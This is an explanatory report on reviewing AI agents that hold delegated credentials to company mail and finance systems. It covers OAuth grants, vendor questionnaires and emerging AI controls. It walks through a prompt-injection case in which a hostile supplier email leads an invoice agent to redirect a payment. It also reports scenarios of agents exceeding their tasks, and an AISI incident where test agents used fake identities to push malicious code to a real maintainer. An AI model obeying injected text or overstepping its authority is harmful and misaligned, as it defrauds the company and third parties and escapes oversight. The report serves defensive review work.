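# Security Reviews for AI Agents with Delegated Access to Enterprise Systems

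## How outside software and AI agents get access to company systems

Before a company connects outside software to its mail, files, finance or customer systems, its security staff usually conduct a standard review of the vendor, using a questionnaire, an audit report and a test summary. These reviews now include some AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools with little or no human input between steps.

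The discussion below uses an invented example in which a vendor hosts an invoice agent on its own servers and an accounts clerk wants the agent to act on their behalf. The clerk's account can read three shared mailboxes, edit 4,000 supplier records and submit payments of up to $10,000 each. The agent needs only one of those mailboxes, read access to purchase orders and permission to draft payments. A reviewer has to decide whether to allow the connection because it would give an outside company a working credential for the mail and finance systems, and the easiest credential to grant may carry far more of the clerk's access than the task needs. Once connected, the agent will read emails from strangers and act on them without anyone checking each step.

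### The OAuth grant, step by step

Applications that wanted a user's data once had to ask for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got overly broad access, and the user could not limit how long the access lasted or which data it covered. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected. OAuth is the common standard that lets a user or administrator give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The application gets a separate credential with its own limits and lifetime.

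The standard has four roles. In the example the clerk is the resource owner, the vendor's agent is the client, the company's sign-in service is the authorization server, and the mail and finance systems are resource servers. (The label "resource owner" fits badly inside a company. The invoices belong to the employer and the clerk only has the use of them, which is a good reason for administrators to have a say in the grant.) An ordinary grant then goes like this:

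1. The vendor registers its application with the sign-in service and receives an identifier and a secret, which the application later uses to prove that it is the registered one.
2. The clerk presses "connect". The vendor's site sends the clerk's browser to the sign-in service with a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as reading mail.
3. The clerk signs in at the sign-in service, so the vendor never sees the password. A consent prompt shows the permissions and the publisher's name, and the clerk or an administrator agrees or refuses.
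4. The sign-in service returns the browser to the vendor's site with a code. The vendor's server exchanges the code for an access token, which is the credential it will present with each request, and often a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens.
5. The vendor stores the tokens. For applications that run on a web server, Hardt puts them on that server, out of the user's reach, and Google tells developers to keep the refresh token for future use.
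6. The agent calls the mail or finance system and presents the access token. The system checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then answers. When the access token expires, the vendor's server uses the refresh token to get another.

The last step does not need the clerk. The agent can read the mailbox at night or while the clerk is on leave, because the clerk approved its access with one click months earlier.

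Who can make that click depends on the platform and its settings. On Microsoft's identity platform, users can consent for their own data, while an administrator can consent for the whole organisation. Microsoft's managed default policy, which new customers start with, no longer lets ordinary users approve most applications that ask for any of a long list of mail, shared-mailbox, calendar, chat and file permissions. If the example company keeps its mail there and hasn't changed the default, the clerk cannot connect the agent to a shared mailbox without an administrator's approval. Microsoft added further mail-related permissions to that default from June 2026 but left existing consents in place, so applications that employees had already approved keep their access (Microsoft, 2026).

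### Service accounts and API keys

Delegated access is access that a person or organisation grants to software so that it can act for them. Microsoft uses the term only when an application acts on behalf of a signed-in user. Such an application cannot access anything that the user cannot.

Software can also sign in as itself. Google describes a service account as belonging to an application rather than to an individual user. The application uses a private key to prove its identity and receives an access token, without showing any user a consent prompt. Microsoft calls this app-only access and normally requires an administrator to approve it. In Microsoft's example, an application with the Files.Read.All permission can read every file in the organisation when it acts as itself, but only the files a user can open when it acts on that user's behalf.

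A service account can still be the safer choice. If the finance system lets an administrator create an account that can only read purchase orders and draft payments, the invoice agent would have less power under that account than under the clerk's. The danger is a permission that sounds narrow but applies to the whole company because no user's own access limits it.

A static API key, a fixed string that the software sends with every call, is cruder than either arrangement. In the simplest case, it works for anyone who holds it until somebody replaces it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials, including API keys and passwords, and recommends short-lived ones limited to a task and a destination. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber agencies from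 the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, explains that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly, and can then act under a trusted agent's identity.

### What makes an agent different from fixed software

Everything so far also applies to simpler software, such as a calendar plug-in. To show what an agent adds, OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent might handle the same invoice work when a document-signing subscription it relies on is about to lapse. The employee sees that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to someone more senior. The program stops because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal would help get the invoices processed and try to pay. Even if the supplier and amount were within the agent's limits, the payment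 would commit the company to a contract that nobody there had decided on.

The model is the part that makes such inferences, but it is only one part of the agent. Around it are:

- instructions, the text in which the vendor or the customer describes the job
- tools, the actions the model can ask for, such as "find purchase order" or "draft payment"
- connectors, the components that link the agent to outside systems and expose those systems' actions as tools
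- memory, whatever the agent keeps from one task to the next, for example that a supplier changed banks in March
- the harness, the surrounding program that runs all of this

On a typical run, the harness gives the model its instructions, the new email and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to look up a purchase order. The harness makes the call with the stored token, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a request for a draft payment or stops. The token doesn't have to pass through the model, and OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the model's text altogether. This keeps the model from copying the token into an answer or an email, but it doesn't prevent badly chosen calls, because the harness uses the same token for those too.

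Agents also receive different input from ordinary applications. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that ordinary applications take button clicks and completed forms, which leave a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may get a scanned invoice or a long forwarded email thread and have to work out from it what the user wants and how far the agent's authority goes.

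South notes that many tools are wrappers around programming interfaces that a system already had, with a description added so that a model can find and call them. The most widely used way to offer them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server gives access to a system, such as the finance system, through tools, which the model can call, and resources, which are read-only data that the application supplies to the model. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, and the directory for its Claude models listed over 950 servers. A reviewer should expect to encounter MCP, although download counts don't reliably show how many companies have connected anything important to it.

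MCP adds a second sign-in to the OAuth sequence. The agent signs in to the MCP server, which then has to sign in to the finance system. South found in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this second sign-in, which often relied on custom code. The protocol's original design had no authentication. The July 2026 version aligns its authorization with the OAuth systems that companies already run, which mainly helps with the first sign-in. Anthropic lets an administrator authorize a connector once for a whole organisation, after which employees get it at their first login through their existing groups. This saves work and lets the company control access in one place, but the clerk in the example might never see a consent prompt, and the administrator's single decision would apply to everyone in the group.

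### Who runs the agent

A vendor can host the agent, as in the example, or the company can run it on its own machines and send only requests to the model to an outside provider. OpenAI divides the responsibilities roughly as follows.

| | Vendor hosts the agent | Company runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and the machines it runs on | Vendor | Company |
| Protection of stored credentials | Vendor, where its platform holds them | Company |
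| Running the model | Vendor or its model supplier | Model provider, which also processes the data the agent sends it |
| Who may use the agent and what it may reach | Company | Company |
| When a person must approve an action | Company | Company |

OpenAI sells agents and platforms for them, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided, and the last two rows leave much of it with the customer. That is still hard to dispute, because only the company knows which mailbox the task needs. However, the customer often can't check what the first two rows cover. In the invoice example, the company can choose the scopes, narrow the clerk's account and set rules in the finance system itself, but it depends on whatever evidence the vendor can provide that the refresh token is safe.

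Mixed arrangements are common enough that a review should check for them. A harness on the vendor's servers may call a connector that the company runs, and OpenAI considers the company responsible for that connector even when the request comes from outside. Vendor-hosted agents can also reach systems that aren't on the public internet. Anthropic is previewing tunnels that let Claude reach MCP servers inside a private network without opening the firewall to inbound connections.

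A harness also does not guarantee containment. It coordinates the work and may add restrictions, but OpenAI warns that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs. A reviewer who knows only that an agent runs in a managed harness therefore does not know what the agent is cut off from.

### Basic security terms

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to information. A principal is a person, organisation or piece of software that a system can identify and give permissions to. When an agent acts for a clerk, there are two identities to verify, and a token may name both or only one. Even if the finance system correctly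 identifies the caller and confirms that the payment is within the caller's permissions, it may have no way to check whether the payment is part of the job.

Least privilege, one of eight design principles in the same 1975 paper, means that each principal holds only the permissions its task needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission. The invoice agent violates least privilege if it can edit even one supplier record.

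Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI model reads, such as an email, to change what the model does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An invoice from an unknown sender could also carry hidden instructions.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority and has induced it to do so. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory. A user named the billing file in that directory as the destination for debugging output. The compiler could not distinguish its own authority from the user's, so it overwrote the billing records.

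## What standard vendor security reviews ask and assume

A standard review usually starts with an intake form. The person requesting the software describes what it is for, what data it will handle and which company systems it will connect to. Security staff use the answers to assign the vendor a risk tier, which determines how much checking follows. The invoice vendor belongs near the top because of the access it would get. A company that tiers its vendors by contract value would rank it too low, since an agent for a single clerk might cost very little.

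Next, the vendor fills in a questionnaire and sends supporting documents. Reviewers often rely most on the SOC 2 report, which contains an outside accounting firm's opinion on the vendor's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the vendor had designed those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. The reviewer should check that the report's system description includes the product under review, and then read the exceptions the auditor found. The list of controls that the auditor assumes customers will operate is also worth reading. For the invoice agent, that list could well include limiting what the connected account can do, in which case the assurance from a clean report would depend on work the customer hasn't done yet.

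A certification body issues an ISO 27001 certificate after auditing how the vendor identifies security risks, chooses controls and checks them. Each certificate has a stated scope, and a reviewer learns very little about a new agent from one that covers only the vendor's older expense-reporting product. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud services, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) to collect SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports and check whether their scope included AI-specific risks. Many vendors also send a summary of their latest penetration test, but rarely the full report. The summary gives the dates, the targets, the number of serious weaknesses that hired testers found and which of them the vendor has fixed.

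The contract sets out the vendor's obligations, such as how quickly it must report a breach, whether it must let the customer audit it and when it must delete the customer's data. Someone with authority to accept the remaining risk then approves the connection, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Companies commonly repeat the review every year for vendors in the top tier.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to assess technology suppliers before signing a contract. Joint guidance issued by US banking regulators in 2023 sets a similar expectation for banks, in proportion to the risk.

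### The two common questionnaires

The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, comes from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. Its *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists 21 risk domains, including access control, artificial intelligence, physical security and "Nth party management", meaning the vendor's own suppliers and theirs in turn. The organisation maps the questions to DORA and the US guidance, among many other rules, and charges $7,000 a year for a corporate licence.

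Few customers send the full SIG library. It holds 1,855 questions, according to ComplyDog's *What is a SIG questionnaire*, and each customer picks a set from it. Shared Assessments' *Which SIG Should I Use?* (2023) recommends the ready-made SIG Lite for lower-risk vendors or as a first pass, and the longer SIG Core for medium to high risk. ComplyDog found conflicting published counts for both, with SIG Core cited at 825 and 855 questions and SIG Lite at 126, 128 and 150, and attributes much of the variation to the annual release cycle. A reviewer who receives a finished SIG should therefore note which release and which set the vendor answered, since the vendor could have answered anywhere from just over a hundred questions to more than 800. In March 2026, Shared Assessments (2026) moved the questionnaire from an Excel workbook to a web platform without changing its content.

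The other common instrument is the Cloud Security Alliance's Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ). Vendors answer each question yes, no or not applicable, with space to justify the answer. The questions follow the alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for cloud services. A vendor can answer once and publish the result in the alliance's public STAR registry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Application Security Platform* (2025), the registry entry for a product from the security company Thales, includes a CAIQ self-assessment. Publishing one set of answers saves time, but because the vendor wrote them for all its customers, they can't reflect what any one customer plans to connect.

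### What a good access-control answer proves

The access-control questions in a standard review are the ones most closely related to delegated credentials. The four below paraphrase controls in the alliance's guidelines. The evidence column requires more than a yes or no because a written policy doesn't prove that the vendor follows it.

| Question to the vendor | Good evidence | What it proves |
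|---|---|---|
| Does everyone with access to your systems have their own identity, so that you can trace activity to one person? | An export of accounts with no shared logins, and a sample of the logs | The vendor could find out which engineer opened a customer's mail |
| Do privileged users, and anyone who handles sensitive data, sign in with more than a password? | The sign-in policy as configured, with its list of exemptions | A stolen password alone won't open the systems where the vendor keeps customers' tokens |
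| Do you review everyone's access at least once a year? | The last completed review, with the decisions and the dates of removals | Somebody looked, and acted on what they found |
| How soon do you remove access when people leave or change jobs? | Tickets for recent leavers, set against their leaving dates | Former staff can't go on signing in |

If the invoice vendor can back up its answers to all four questions, a thief or a disgruntled former employee will find it harder to get at the clerk's refresh token. But all four questions are about the vendor's people and machines, so the vendor would give the same answers whether the token let the agent only read one mailbox or do everything the clerk's account can do.

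### Reviews that platforms run

The platforms that hold the data run their own reviews before they let an application ask many users for powerful permissions. Google's *Restricted scope verification* describes one of the stricter ones. Google labels some scopes "sensitive" and a smaller group, which give wide access to user data, "restricted." A developer who wants a restricted scope must explain how the application will use it and why a narrower scope wouldn't do. The developer must also record a video that shows the consent process and the features that each sensitive or restricted scope enables. The requirement that comes closest to describing an agent applies to task automation platforms, whose videos must also show how users create automated workflows and in which directions their data flows.

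An application that can access restricted data from or through a server, as a vendor-hosted agent can, also needs a security assessment by a Google-approved assessor at least every 12 months. The next assessment may be due sooner if the developer adds a restricted scope that the last one didn't cover.

The assessment follows a scheme described in the App Defense Alliance's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*. Assessors test web applications against 14 categories of a public application security standard, in one of three tiers. The tier depends on the number of users, the scopes and other features of the application, according to Google's *Security Assessment*. The App Defense Alliance's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023) cut the list of requirements from 134 to 73 and made applications clear all of them. In the middle tier, a scanning tool checks the functional requirements. For the other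 requirements in that tier, the App Defense Alliance's *Get to know & accelerate CASA* accepts existing certifications together with the developer's own attestation, so even this review depends partly on the vendor's word.

An application that passes receives a letter from the assessor, and customers should ask for it and check its date and tier. Google says the purpose of the assessment is to verify that an application can handle data securely and delete it when a user asks, so an agent that pays the wrong supplier could still pass.

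Google also seems to sort scopes with more concern for exposed data than for harmful actions. Most Gmail scopes, including reading mail, are restricted, but Nango's *Google security review*, a guide from a company that sells integration software, lists sending mail as only sensitive. An agent whose only Gmail permission was to send email as the clerk would therefore need Google's verification but not the security assessment. Applications that a company owns and only its own people use don't need verification. If the example company built the invoice agent itself, Google wouldn't review it, and the only check on the Google side might be approval by the company's administrator.

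### What the 2026 editions added for AI

Both questionnaires now cover AI. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025) announced that the 2026 SIG, due for release on 19 September 2025, would refer to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Shared Assessments says this lets customers assess a vendor's data collection, model training, deployment and monitoring for fairness, transparency and accountability. *SIG 2026*, by Mitratech, which sells software built around the questionnaire, reports that the release added no new risk domains but did add questions on a vendor's critical suppliers. These questions are useful here because the invoice vendor probably buys its model from another company.

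More vendors will presumably now offer an ISO 42001 certificate as evidence. ISO 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 27001, and a certificate shows that an auditor found an organised process for governing AI, with people responsible for it and a routine for assessing risks. This is useful because a vendor with no such process is unlikely to have thought hard about its agent's permissions. But the certificate doesn't show what those permissions are, so the invoice vendor could hold a valid one and still ask for every permission the clerk has.

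The Cloud Security Alliance also wrote a separate catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, and released version 1.1 in June 2026. This version has 247 control objectives, up from 243 in the first version, in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The matrix contains everything in the Cloud Controls Matrix, adds a domain for protecting models, and assigns controls to parties such as the model provider, the application provider and the customer. The matching questionnaire, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), has 320 questions. It pairs each control specification with questions and includes a section where vendors justify their answers and supply evidence.

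Bregkou also compared the matrix with other standards, which helps show which certificates can replace which questions. ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 objectives, partly covers 97 and misses five. That coverage looks generous, because Bregkou also describes ISO 42001 as setting requirements and high-level objectives, with the matrix supplying the practical detail. AIUC-1, a certification made for AI agents, fully covers only 70 objectives and misses 104, but by design it leaves 97 of those 104 to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. A vendor that offers an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore also be able to produce one for ISO 27001 or SOC 2.

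Vendors have begun to publish AI-CAIQ answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026), a February registry entry for an Australian software company, contains a self-assessment against version 1.0.2. Customers should check which version an entry uses, since answers from before June 2026 can't cover the changes the alliance made that month.

### Agents and delegation in the AI Controls Matrix

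One control in the matrix, AIS-11, is a single short instruction to establish security boundaries for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for auditors is more detailed. Auditors should request a list of agent roles, with the APIs each can call and the actions each may perform. They should verify that technical controls enforce these limits, check the logs for unapproved tool calls, and find out whether users can override the agent or must confirm its steps in sensitive areas. For the invoice agent, this would produce a list of tools, and a reviewer could see whether "submit payment" was on it.

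Another control, IAM-18, restricts agents to the tools they need for the job at hand and cites least privilege by name. The requirement is right, but its audit steps are weaker. Auditors check for written policies, limits on which staff may configure and run agents, separation of duties, safe storage and rotation of the agent's credentials, logs, and approval of emergency overrides. None of the six steps requires the auditor to compare the tools an agent has with the tools its task needs, so a vendor could do well on all of them with an agent that can edit all 4,000 supplier records.

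Another control covers running AI tools and plugins in isolated environments. Under its guidance, auditors should obtain an inventory that includes agents with system access. A separate control covers helping a model distinguish a user's instructions from data and system instructions, which is relevant to prompt injection. Bregkou lists this separate control among seven AI-specific controls that go beyond the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1.

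None of the fourteen access controls from IAM-05 to IAM-18 mentions an agent that acts with authority delegated by a customer's employee. They cover least privilege, provisioning, reviews, revocation, authentication, credentials and more. The closest is IAM-11, which gives customers a part in approving high-risk privileged roles where they and the vendor have agreed on this. But IAM-11 is about who gets a role, and a clerk who connects an agent lends it an existing role at the customer rather than creating a new one at the vendor. A company that uses the AI-CAIQ will have to add its own questions about whose authority the agent uses.

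### NIST's planned controls for agents

An official list of security controls for AI agents is still some time away. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to issue AI "overlays" for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies and many companies use. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. NIST has proposed overlays for five use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together.

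NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from May, list the agent volume of NIST's control overlay series as NISTIR 8605D and give 2026 to early 2027 as the planned period for the series. More than 500 responses to a government request for information on agent security will feed into it. When NIST last updated the project's page, on 20 October 2026, the use cases for agents were still proposals, and the only draft overlay material there was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. The update mostly changed the series' name to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026. Searches for the series may also need the old abbreviation, COSAiS.

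According to the slides, NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any other software, which supports keeping most of the standard review's questions. The slides also describe a separate, ongoing NIST project on agent identity that covers access delegation, which the AI-CAIQ leaves out. The project aims to link specific users to the agents that act for them, so that someone remains accountable for what the agents do.

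### What the reviews take for granted

All of these instruments depend on a reviewer being able to define where the product begins and ends. A SOC 2 report covers the system in its description, an ISO certificate covers a stated scope, and Google assesses one registered application at a time. That boundary is fairly easy to define for a payroll service or a calendar plug-in, but an agent's boundary changes each time the customer adds a connector.

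Standard reviews also assume that the product will keep behaving as it did during the review. Google's demonstration video is good evidence about software that responds the same way to the same click, but weaker evidence about an agent, which may handle the next invoice differently.

Standard reviews also assume that permissions stay fixed, or at least change slowly enough for a yearly check. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for access reviews at least annually or after significant changes, and Google's cycle runs for 12 months. Both allow an earlier review if something changes, but someone has to notice the change and decide that it warrants one. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes conventional access management, too, as built for human users and relatively static machine identities.

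The largest assumption in these reviews is that the vendor is what needs assessing. A questionnaire covers the vendor's staff, servers, suppliers and policies, but not the reasons for the customer's own permissions, such as why a clerk who handles invoices can edit 4,000 supplier records. Under OpenAI's division of responsibilities, the customer decides what an agent may access. In the invoice example, most of the excess access comes from the customer's side, so the connection could be a bad idea even if the vendor got a perfect score.

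The standard review is still useful for agents. An attacker can steal tokens from an agent's vendor through an ordinary break-in, and the standard questions are the right ones for assessing that risk.

### How far to trust the answers

Vendors write questionnaire answers about themselves, a weakness that predates agents. A customer can check some answers by asking for the account export or the last access review, or by comparing them with the SOC 2 report. A vendor can also pay for an outside audit, which the Cloud Security Alliance offers as the second level of its AI registry programme, above self-assessment. IntuitionLabs' *AI vendor security assessment*, from a consultancy that advises life-science companies, therefore goes too far when it argues that the buyer "has no practical way to test any individual answer". But these checks and audits take time or money, and many answers probably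 go unchecked in a busy review.

IntuitionLabs offers an opinion but no data on whether good answers predict fewer breaches. The questionnaires' publishers don't settle the question either. When Shared Assessments announced the 2026 SIG, it promoted the questionnaire's consistency, clarity and reduction in duplicated work, but gave no figures for later breaches at vendors that had answered well. A proper test would need vendors' old answers and a record of their later breaches. SIG answers mostly stay between the vendor and its customers. The STAR registry would be a better source because its entries are public and dated, although vendors who choose to publish may be more careful than the rest. A reviewer shouldn't treat a high score as an estimate of how likely a breach is.

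A better defence of questionnaires is that a contract can make the vendor's answers binding, which is useful even if they predict nothing. A vendor that said it protected every privileged account with a second sign-in factor, and didn't, has broken the contract, and the customer may be able to leave or recover some of its losses. The prospect of being bound also gives the vendor a reason to fix problems before it answers. However, liability caps often limit what a customer can recover, and a small vendor may have little money to pay. More importantly for agents, the vendor is bound only on what the customer asked about. If nobody asked whose authority the invoice agent uses or which tools it can call, every answer could be true and the customer would still have no promise to enforce when the agent changes a supplier's bank details.

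## How an agent with delegated credentials changes the threat model

A standard review mostly checks how well a vendor keeps intruders away from its systems and its customers' tokens. But an attacker who knows the address of a mailbox that the invoice agent reads can attack the agent without breaking into anything.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace such an attack in six steps, starting with a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. Suppose the invoice vendor has taken the easiest credential to grant, a token that carries all of the clerk's access. The path would then look like this:

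1. The clerk authorises the agent to read invoices in one mailbox and draft payments.
2. The agent reads an email that appears to come from a regular supplier.
3. Besides the invoice, the email contains an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details and pay the balance today.
4. The agent passes the job to a payment tool, but leaves out the rule that it may only draft payments.
5. The payment tool presents a valid token to the finance system, with requests to change the supplier's record and submit a payment of $9,400.
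6. The finance system confirms that the token is genuine and that the clerk may edit supplier records and submit payments of up to $10,000. It carries out both requests, because nothing in them shows that they began with a stranger's email.

The path is an illustration from Surapani and colleagues' review of 89 sources, not a record of a real theft. In their version, the payment tool is a second agent that specialises in finance.

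The rule that the agent may draft payments but never submit them disappears at step 4 because it was only in the agent's instructions, and the token contained no such restriction. An ordinary OAuth scope, such as permission to send email, doesn't record the task, the permitted recipients or the person who asked. When one component hands work to another, it may pass on only a partial description, and the next component can't recover any limit missing from it.

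Fraudsters have been sending false bank details to accounts clerks for years, and companies train clerks to phone the supplier on a number they already have. An agent won't make that check unless someone builds it into the agent's workflow. It may also act on text that a clerk would never see, such as white letters on a white page.

### How this differs from Hardy's compiler

The compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records was also a confused deputy, but Surapani and colleagues identify three ways an agent differs from it.

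The compiler followed fixed code, so its maintainers could reproduce the fault and test a repair. That is harder with a model, because its output depends on its entire input and partly on chance. A hostile email that fails once might work later, and an attacker can keep sending variations. A vendor's demonstration in which the agent ignores one such email is therefore weak evidence that it will ignore others.

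At Tymshare, one computer system held the compiler, the user's permissions and the billing file, whereas the authority behind the invoice agent is spread across the clerk, the employer, the vendor, the payment tool and the finance system. The vendor may have a log of the email while the company has a log of the payment, and someone has to combine them to find out what happened.

The third difference is how the hostile request arrives. The Tymshare user needed an account and had to type a command, whereas the invoice agent's attacker puts the request inside content that the agent reads as part of its job. The company can't close the mailbox to strangers because the mailbox is there to receive invoices from outside, so the agent needs permission to read text that nobody has vetted.

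The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers vulnerability to prompt injection inherent in language models. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the attack with an older one, SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't inherently distinguish between instructions and data, so the NCSC calls them an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can train a model to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark which text is data, but the NCSC regards these methods as attempts to impose a distinction that models lack.

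Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce both the risk and the impact of prompt injection, and to consider whether a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model. An invoice agent that only drafts payments might well pass that test, but it is much harder to justify an agent that can redirect a supplier's payments to a new bank account.

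### How the attack gets past a perfect review

The six steps work even if the vendor does well on every part of the standard review, because the attacker never signs in to the vendor's systems or touches the stored token. The vendor could have a SOC 2 report with no exceptions, an ISO 27001 certificate that covers the agent, second-factor sign-in for all its engineers, and same-day removal of leavers' access, and the attack would be unaffected. Even excellent penetration testers may have missed it, because they usually look for ways in that the vendor didn't intend. The mailbox is an intended way in, and they would have tried hostile emails only if the test's scope included them.

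The newer AI questionnaires come closer to covering prompt injection. But a vendor could truthfully answer that it helps its model distinguish instructions from data, and NCSC guidance on such methods suggests the attack could still occasionally succeed.

The customer's own controls would also work as designed. The finance system would enforce the $10,000 limit on each payment, but that limit doesn't cap the total. If the agent uses the clerk's identity, the log would accurately show that the clerk's account submitted the payment. Neither control checks whether the payment is part of the job. According to Surapani and colleagues, the permission systems of the large cloud providers can restrict the categories of tool an agent may call, but they don't record which user's task justifies a particular call.

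Moving the check near the model lets it take account of the task and the email, but software that calls the tool by another route may bypass it. Moving it into the finance system makes it much harder to bypass, but there it can often evaluate only the credential.

Some harmful sequences consist entirely of permitted steps. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. If one of the clerk's other mailboxes held contract talks and the agent could also send mail, a hostile email might get the agent to send the company's negotiating position to the other side. A reviewer who had approved each permission separately would miss this risk.

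The vendor might not have to report what happened. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US think tank Technology Policy Institute, summarises more than 80 of the replies to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to the summary, both Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the incident definitions in a federal security law and in NIST's incident-response guide don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. A vendor contract that defines an incident as unauthorised access to the vendor's systems could have the same gap, because nobody gained such access in the six steps.

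### When a colleague uses the agent's access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners describe how a user with few permissions can manipulate a highly privileged agent into doing what the user couldn't do directly. In one of their scenarios, an organisation has given an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

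Their procurement scenario is closer to the invoice example. To reduce friction, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

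The attacker in that scenario comes in through a tool, but an employee could exploit the same arrangement. If the example company gave the invoice agent an account that could submit payments and let the whole purchasing team send it requests, a trainee with no payment rights could ask it to pay an invoice. The finance system would check the agent's rights, not the trainee's. The scenario also shows how risk tiers can underrate a tool. A currency converter holds no sensitive data, so a standard review might barely look at it, even though its output goes straight to an agent that can approve payments.

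The agencies group the risks of agents into five categories:

- privilege risks, such as more access than the task needs, or an attacker who poses as an agent
- design and configuration risks, such as a permission check that runs only at start-up, so that an outdated approval stays in force
- behaviour risks, including shortcuts, misread instructions, deception and manipulation by attackers
- structural risks, where a fault in one agent, tool or outside component spreads to the others
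- accountability risks, where scattered logs and long chains of decisions make it hard to establish what caused an action

The categories overlap, and the procurement scenario involves most of them. They are more useful for checking that a review hasn't missed something than for sorting findings.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the invoice agent as long as it can submit payments. It might also rule out the drafting version, since suppliers' emails contain bank details. Some companies will find that too strict, but a reviewer who approves such an agent should know that doing so goes against the advice of six government agencies.

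### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is trying to misuse it. When NIST announced its request for information, it listed this as a separate class of risk, in which models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, if the invoice agent were instructed to clear overdue invoices and nobody approved its drafts in time, it might submit the payments itself, because the clerk's token would let it.

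The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents using seven different models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

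A reviewer can't use 10 in 122 as a failure rate for business agents. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions, many of them as part of one sustained effort. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them appear unsolvable within the intended scope, although some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. AISI doesn't know how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

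The cause of these incidents is more relevant to a company than their frequency. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and some used it to reach strangers. No agent escaped from its isolated environment. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A company that leaves the invoice agent with the clerk's full access takes a similar risk each time the vendor moves to a more capable model, probably without a new review.

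AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July 2026, three days after it began, because data was leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI then contained it within about an hour. An unwanted payment to a real supplier would be harder to spot because it would look like any other payment.

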